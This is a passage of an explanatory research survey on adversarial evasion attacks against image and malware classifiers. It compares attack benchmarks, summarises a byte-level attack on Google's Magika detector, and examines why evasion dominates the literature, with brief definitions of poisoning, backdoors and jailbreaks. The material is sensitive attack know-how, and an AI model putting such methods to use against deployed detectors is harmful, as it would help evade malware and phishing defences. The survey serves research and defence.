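| Optimiser | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2 | ImageNet, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithm | 97.4%, 4.2 | 90%, 4.5 |
| SHADE (differential evolution) | 89.6%, 15.4 | 80%, 14.2 |
| JADE (differential evolution) | 81.8%, 6.2 | 80%, 7.0 |
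| Standard differential evolution | 74.0%, 5.4 | 80%, 1.7 |
| SADE (differential evolution) | 66.2%, 4.8 | 80%, 16.5 |
| Grey Wolf Optimizer | 62.3%, 9.4 | 90%, 5.5 |
| INFO | 53.2%, 1.0 | 50%, 1.0 |

Zarzecki and Arabas describe the second number as a count of queries, but it is more likely a count of iterations. If it counted queries, INFO's value of 1.0 would mean that every successful attack by INFO worked on its first query. If each iteration takes 500 queries, the evolutionary algorithm needed about 2,100 queries on CIFAR-10 and SHADE about 7,700. Zarzecki and Arabas name these two algorithms as the best overall because both combined high success rates with small perturbations.

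The test provides little evidence of how these optimisers compare with specialised attacks. It included neither Square Attack nor any gradient-based attack, and the success rates suggest that it used only about 77 CIFAR-10 images and 20 ImageNet images. The budgets were also very large, since ε = 0.2 lets every pixel value change by 51 brightness levels. When the team removed the size penalty, every success on CIFAR-10 came in the first iteration, and at ε = 0.2 most of the optimisers still succeeded on more than half of the images. Random noise was therefore probably enough to fool the network on many of them.

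Suwandi and Yin (2026) compared nine general-purpose methods in *GRAPE*, most of them forms of Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results of past queries and uses it to choose the next one. Their own method, GRAPE, uses the model to estimate the gradient, makes a few queries to improve the estimate, and then moves in the direction with the largest expected gain.

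On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.2, GRAPE needed an average of 341 queries, the next-best method 1,123 and plain random search 3,222. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the averages were 216, 719 and 1,971. These results show that an attack using an estimated gradient can need far fewer queries than plain random search, but the comparison left out Square Attack, a much stronger baseline. GRAPE also has to refit its model after every query, and the query counts don't include that computation.

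### A production malware detector

An attack on a deployed system shows how much the effort required depends on the attacker's access. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a neural network that Gmail used to identify file types and send each attachment to a suitable malware scanner. If Magika gets the type wrong, the file may go to a scanner that cannot recognise the threat.

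Their attack uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacement values for each byte, draws random candidates from these lists, and uses the model's loss to choose which candidate to keep. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. The version they attacked reads at most 1,536 bytes of a file, so 13 bytes is less than 1% of its maximum input. After the researchers developed a defence, which Google deployed, an attacker with substantial resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed in 20% of cases.

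Google had released the same Magika parameters that the production system used, so the attackers could compute every gradient on their own machines and submit only the finished file. Such an attack may take thousands of passes as AttackBench counts them, but Gmail would receive only one query.

### What a query costs

The five image benchmarks measure different things, so their scores don't fit on one scale.

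| Study | Attacks | Cost | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinà and colleagues | gradient-based | forward and backward passes, at most 2,000 | perturbation size relative to the best found |
| Scionis and colleagues | ensembles of gradient-based attacks | forward and backward passes, at most 12,000 | the same, and robust accuracy at standard ε |
| Zheng and colleagues | black-box, with and without surrogates | queries to the target | success within a fixed size |
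| Zarzecki and Arabas | general-purpose optimisers | apparently iterations of 500 queries | success within a fixed size |
| Suwandi and Yin | mostly Bayesian optimisation | queries to the target | queries until first success |

Counting forward and backward passes together makes sense for someone with white-box access to the model. Computing the gradient at the input takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so 2,000 passes take similar work whether half are backward or none are.

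This unit doesn't work for an attacker who faces a remote service, which may charge for every forward pass and offers no backward passes. If the attacker uses a copy of the model or a surrogate instead, the main difficulty is obtaining that model.

AttackBench and BlackboxBench also use different kinds of networks. Four of the five CIFAR-10 networks in AttackBench have defences, while four of the six that BlackboxBench uses for query-based attacks were trained normally. A success rate from one benchmark therefore cannot be compared with a perturbation size from the other, even for the same dataset.

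None of these five benchmarks runs both gradient-based and stochastic attacks on the same images and scores each attack by the smallest perturbation it finds. Scionis and colleagues come closest because they include AutoAttack, which contains Square Attack, but they don't score Square Attack separately. Smaller comparisons of this kind exist. In its original tests, Boundary Attack found perturbations roughly the same size as those of white-box attacks but needed far more passes.

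Newer attacks have narrowed that gap. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed between 5,000 and 20,000 queries to reach the ℓ2 perturbation size that DDN reached in 200 passes. These results suggest that an attacker who sees only labels needs roughly dozens of times as many queries to find an equally small perturbation, but the comparison is imprecise because the results come from separate papers that used different networks.

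A direct test would need little new tooling. AttackBench's wrapper already counts forward and backward passes separately and saves the best perturbation, and Cinà and colleagues name black-box attacks as a possible extension. Scionis and colleagues say their method could also include such attacks if the unit of cost were generalised first. It may be simplest to use two units instead, reporting perturbation size against both total computation and the number of queries that reach the target.

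## Why evasion attacks dominate research

Evasion is one of several ways to attack a machine-learning system. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model performs badly. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model err only when an input contains a pattern the attacker has chosen. In model extraction, or model stealing, the attacker queries a model to build a copy of it. Privacy attacks try to recover facts about the training data, such as whether it included a particular record (membership inference).

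Researchers have written more about evasion than about other kinds of attack, although published counts measure its lead only roughly. The reasons are harder to establish, because researchers seldom explain in their papers why they chose one kind of attack over another.

### How much of the research concerns evasion

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, searched the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They kept 88 on attacking or defending machine learning, and assigned each to one main class of attack. The totals from their list are as follows.

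| Year | Evasion | Poisoning | Membership inference | Model extraction | Evasion's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 57% |
| 2020 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 54% |
| 2021 | 20 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 49% |
| Total | 46 | 18 | 16 | 8 | 52% |

Of the 88 papers, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% ran experiments on images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion.

The labels are somewhat loose. Six of the 46 evasion papers mainly propose a system for another task, such as detecting phishing, and also test it against evasion. One attack counted as evasion tampers with the hardware, not the input. The list also labels HopSkipJump, an attack, as a defence.

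The exclusions have a larger effect on evasion's share. Apruzzese and colleagues started with 131 candidate papers and dropped 43, including all those on federated learning, where many devices train a shared model together. If none of the 43 concerned evasion, it would account for 35% of the candidates, so its majority depends on which papers are excluded.

Security conferences also publish only part of this research. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. AI conferences and journals had published 629 of the attack and defence papers, while security conferences and journals had published 279.

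A second well-known figure comes from Nicholas Carlini's list of adversarial example papers. The list had more than 1,000 papers in November 2019, according to a reading guide by Carlini (2018), and 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation. The list shows how fast the subject grew, but it doesn't show evasion's share of research because it leaves out every other kind of attack.

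Country figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory imply a total of about 33,000 articles on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024. Carlini's list is about 41% as long, but that ratio isn't a usable estimate of evasion's share because the two collections cover different years and kinds of publication.

Newer counts use other categories. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a dataset of attacks published since 2010 in selected conferences and journals. Computer vision accounted for 56% of the papers and cybersecurity for 21%. More than 80% of the recorded attacks were integrity attacks, which make a model give wrong outputs. This is consistent with evasion dominating the field, but the category also includes backdoors. A language model extracted the records, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8.

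*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still describes most attack research as being about evasion, but bases this on earlier work. Zhang's 2026 figures can neither confirm nor refute this, because they depend on which reviews were in the sample. A single review of black-box evasion attacks supplied 172 of the 644 attack papers.

Jailbreaks complicate the count further. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Like an evasion attack, it changes only the input to a trained model, but there may be no original input to stay close to and no single correct label.

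Evasion's share of research in 2026 depends partly on whether jailbreaks count as evasion. Zhang groups surveys of jailbreaks under language models, separately from adversarial examples. The four language-model surveys cite 156 attack papers in total, and the five on adversarial examples cite 288. These totals may count some papers more than once, so they are a poor guide to the size of either field. The security-conference count ends in 2021, before most jailbreak research.

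### What an experiment costs

One possible explanation is that evasion experiments take little compute. Attacking 1,000 images for 1,000 steps takes a million forward–backward passes, while training a network on 50,000 images for 100 epochs (complete passes through the data) takes five million. An evasion attacker can test every candidate on the same trained model, whereas a poisoning attacker has to train a new one to find out whether the poison works.

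The table extends this arithmetic to other experiments, assuming the same network throughout.

| Experiment | Forward–backward passes |
|---|---|
| Evasion, 1,000 images, 100 steps | 0.1 million |
| Evasion, 1,000 images, 1,000 steps | 1 million |
| Fine-tuning on 50,000 images for 5 epochs | 0.25 million |
| One full training run | 5 million |
| Poisoning, ten settings, one training run each | 50 million |
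| Carlini–Wagner, 1,000 images, 20 values of c, 10,000 steps each | 200 million |
| Poisoning, 100 revisions of the poison, retraining after each | 500 million |

The last row describes an attacker who optimises the poison in the most direct way. Each change to the data changes the trained model, so the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. Training is also random, so a careful researcher would repeat each run several times to separate the poison's effect from chance.

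But evasion does not always take less computation than poisoning. The Carlini–Wagner attack, at the settings its inventors used to compare loss functions, takes as much computation as 40 training runs. A poisoning researcher can also save computation by briefly training an existing model on new data (fine-tuning). Five epochs of fine-tuning take a quarter as many passes as the million-pass evasion attack. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that 12 of 32 backdoor papers in an earlier survey studied the fine-tuning setting.

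An evasion study can require little equipment. For *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pan and Zufelt (2020), working at a secondary school, ran four gradient attacks on five image datasets with four graphics processors. Their study doesn't show that they chose evasion because of its low cost, and the wider claim that cost influences researchers' choices is still conjecture.

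Computing requirements also don't explain the rise in poisoning research. The computation needed for training may have slowed this work, but the number of poisoning papers in the security-conference count still rose from 3 in 2020 to 11 in 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that researchers were responding to a 2020 survey in which companies named poisoning as their main worry. *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, lists 3 papers from nine leading conferences in 2019 and 24 in 2022.

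### A clear goal and public models

Progress is also simple to measure in evasion. If two attacks fool the same model on the same images, the one with the smaller perturbations is better. For a poisoning attack, researchers have to report at least two quantities, the share of the training data it changes and the damage it does. Grosse and colleagues note that researchers judge model stealing by both the number of queries and the faithfulness of the copy. An attack may do better on one measure and worse on the other, which makes it harder to claim an improvement.

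This explanation is plausible, but no study has tested it directly. Some evidence suggests that researchers concentrate on what is easiest to measure. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on data arranged in rows and columns, found that studies strongly emphasized whether attacks succeed, often neglecting practical questions. Only 15 of the studies it covered tested whether adversarial examples worked on other models.

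Public models make attacks easier to compare. Shapira and colleagues suggest that white-box attacks are prevalent in vision and speech because model designs and datasets are available. But white-box attacks are only slightly more common in those two areas, at about 55% of the records, than they are overall, at 52%.

Published trained models favour evasion research because they let researchers skip the initial training run. Public image collections such as CIFAR-10 don't favour it by themselves, since poisoning researchers can use them just as well.

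Leaderboards such as RobustBench may have helped sustain interest in evasion attacks by giving researchers a score to beat, but they came too late to have started it. RobustBench relies on AutoAttack, which dates from 2020, and Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had already passed 1,000 entries in 2019.

### Attacks as tools for defenders

Better evasion attacks can also help improve models, because adversarial training uses attacks such as PGD to generate training examples. This gives researchers who have no interest in crime a reason to study evasion.

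In the security-conference count, with HopSkipJump moved to the attacks, defences account for a smaller share of evasion papers (11 of 46) than of poisoning papers (6 of 18). One might expect the opposite if demand from defenders were the main cause of evasion's dominance. However, the numbers are small, and security conferences may be the wrong place to look. In Zhang's sample, security venues published 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper, while AI venues published 1.1. Adversarial training could still have driven much of the work on evasion at AI conferences, but these figures cannot show whether it did because they combine all classes of attack.

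Zhang attributes the general surplus of attack papers over defence papers to how reviewers judge them. An attack paper has to show that one system fails under some conditions, whereas a defence paper has to show that a system holds up against attackers who adapt to it. This probably encourages attack papers, but it applies to poisoning and model extraction too, so it cannot explain why evasion attacks dominate.

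In Zhang's sample, the ratio of attack papers to defence papers was highest in computer vision. It was 4.6 at CVPR, 10 at ICCV and 17 at ECCV, the field's three main conferences. Zhang thinks this likely reflects the long influence of research on adversarial examples.

### Early results and habit

Apruzzese and colleagues trace the field's popularity to the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which showed that deep networks have adversarial examples. The result was easy to grasp, since anyone could see that the network gave different labels to two nearly identical pictures. It also concerned a technology that was spreading fast.

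The growth came some years after the original discovery, however. Vision papers in the dataset of Shapira and colleagues rose sharply from 2017 and peaked in 2021. In that period there were three times as many of them as cybersecurity papers and ten times as many as papers on language processing. The timing fits the arrival of strong, reusable attacks such as Carlini–Wagner and PGD at least as well as the original discovery. Deep learning in general was also growing then, so the timing does not establish a single cause.

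The evidence for habit is more direct. Pan and Zufelt say they used white-box attacks because most popular methods are gradient-based and because this would make their results easier to compare with existing work. They also say they concentrated on evasion because it is prevalent. This is only one paper, but the same reasoning would apply to almost anyone entering the field. Each new evasion study adds to the results available for comparison, so evasion's early lead can grow even if the original reasons for it have disappeared.

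The review of tabular attacks similarly found that most gradient-based methods were adapted from image attacks, with extra rules to keep the altered records feasible. The original methods were designed for pixels, and making small changes to every value in a tabular record may make no sense.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The most persistent criticism of this research is that criminals don't attack classifiers this way. Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom work in industry, support this criticism with several case studies.

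At Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers of defence. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Only the fourth examines the content with the kind of deep network that most evasion papers attack. A spammer usually cannot tell which layer blocked them, and the first layer is designed to stop the rapid, repeated queries that black-box attacks need.

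In another case study, the researchers looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had used simple tricks that didn't require gradients. 25 pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurry logo, and 20 used cropping. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd".

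The search covered only pages on which the detector was uncertain, so the analysts would not have seen an adversarial phishing page that the detector confidently accepted. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that nobody can prove from a finished page how its designer made it. The study is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are absent.

In two contests, people used expert knowledge to evade every detector they faced. In 2021, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team made its last submission on day 42, while the person who used 608 queries finished on day 12. Researchers usually compare black-box attacks by number of queries, but that ranking did not account for most of the human effort.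 In a 2020 malware contest, the winners evaded every detector by embedding the malware in another program. One of those detectors stopped 77% of the malware that all the contestants submitted.

Defenders also consider cost. Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks, not finding an adversarial example. The attacks must have no telltale pattern, he said, because a company that spots one can block them all. He also asked why Sophos should give priority to adversarial examples when so many simpler attacks already got through.

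### What practitioners report

Surveys of practitioners support part of this criticism. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a 2020 survey of 28 companies found that most didn't know how to respond to attacks on machine learning and worried mainly about poisoning. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* similarly reports that researchers focus on evasion, while practitioners worry about poisoning and model theft.

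However, practitioners' fears may not match attackers' actual capabilities. Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could access in their systems. The percentages below are shares of the whole sample, including people who skipped some questions.

| Attack | Access it needs | Systems that allow it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | inputs and outputs | 34.6% |
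| Model stealing | inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Poisoning | training data, directly | 6.6% |

These figures count against gradient attacks on the deployed model, but not against evasion in general. Black-box evasion was possible about five times as often as direct poisoning. Attackers could also poison training data indirectly, by tampering with public sources. About half of the sample took at least some of their training data from such sources or didn't know how much they took. Practitioners could report only the access they knew about, so the true exposure may be higher.

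Grosse and colleagues also criticise black-box research for assuming unrealistic numbers of queries. Of the 11 evasion attacks they compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range. This comparison overstates the mismatch, because attacks that need this many queries also work on systems with higher limits or none, which about 24% of participants reported.

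Attackers who could feasibly get access don't necessarily use it. The AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022, but Apruzzese and colleagues found two matches in it for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

### The case for worst-case tests

The usual defense of gradient attacks is that they measure a model's robustness, whether or not any criminal would use them. The developer has the parameters, so computing gradients is easy. An attacker using another method might also find any adversarial example that a gradient attack finds. A model that truly has no adversarial examples within a given perturbation budget is safe from every attacker who stays within that budget, including those who rely on guesswork.

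Apruzzese and colleagues accept much of this. They think researchers can reasonably assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, and object mainly when a study ignores the rest of the system or the resources an attack requires. In his exchange with Berlin, the researcher Battista Biggio agreed that ℓp norms are of little use for malware, but argued that attacks can still reveal which designs are especially insecure, such as deep networks that read a program's raw bytes.

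The disagreement is therefore less about gradients than about which changes a test should allow. The worst case under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is the worst only among tiny changes to pixels. Cropping a logo or replacing it with another changes some pixels by far more than that, so a model could withstand every change within the budget and still fail on the phishing pages in the case study. Researchers can allow different changes, but they then lose the simple common scale that makes results easy to compare.

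A worst-case test also needs a strong attack. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) studied neural networks that detect intrusions from 12 to 123 traffic features. They call white-box access highly unrealistic for such systems, but use gradient attacks as a benchmark because these represent the worst case.

In about 2,200 experiments by elShehaby and Matrawy, small ReLU networks with few features resisted attacks best. At ε = 0.5, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against their recommended design, which had one hidden layer and 30 features, and more than 50% of the time against deeper ReLU networks with adversarial training. But they attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, and all three of their attacks (FGSM, PGD and a version of PGD without the random start) follow the gradient. If their explanation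 is right, some of the measured robustness may only mean that these attacks failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

In their work on Google's file-type detector, Nasr and colleagues describe one way to address both problems. They consider an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, without using gradients. This is closer to the guesswork seen in practice, and the same test would have shown whether the small intrusion detectors had fewer adversarial examples or ones that were harder to find.
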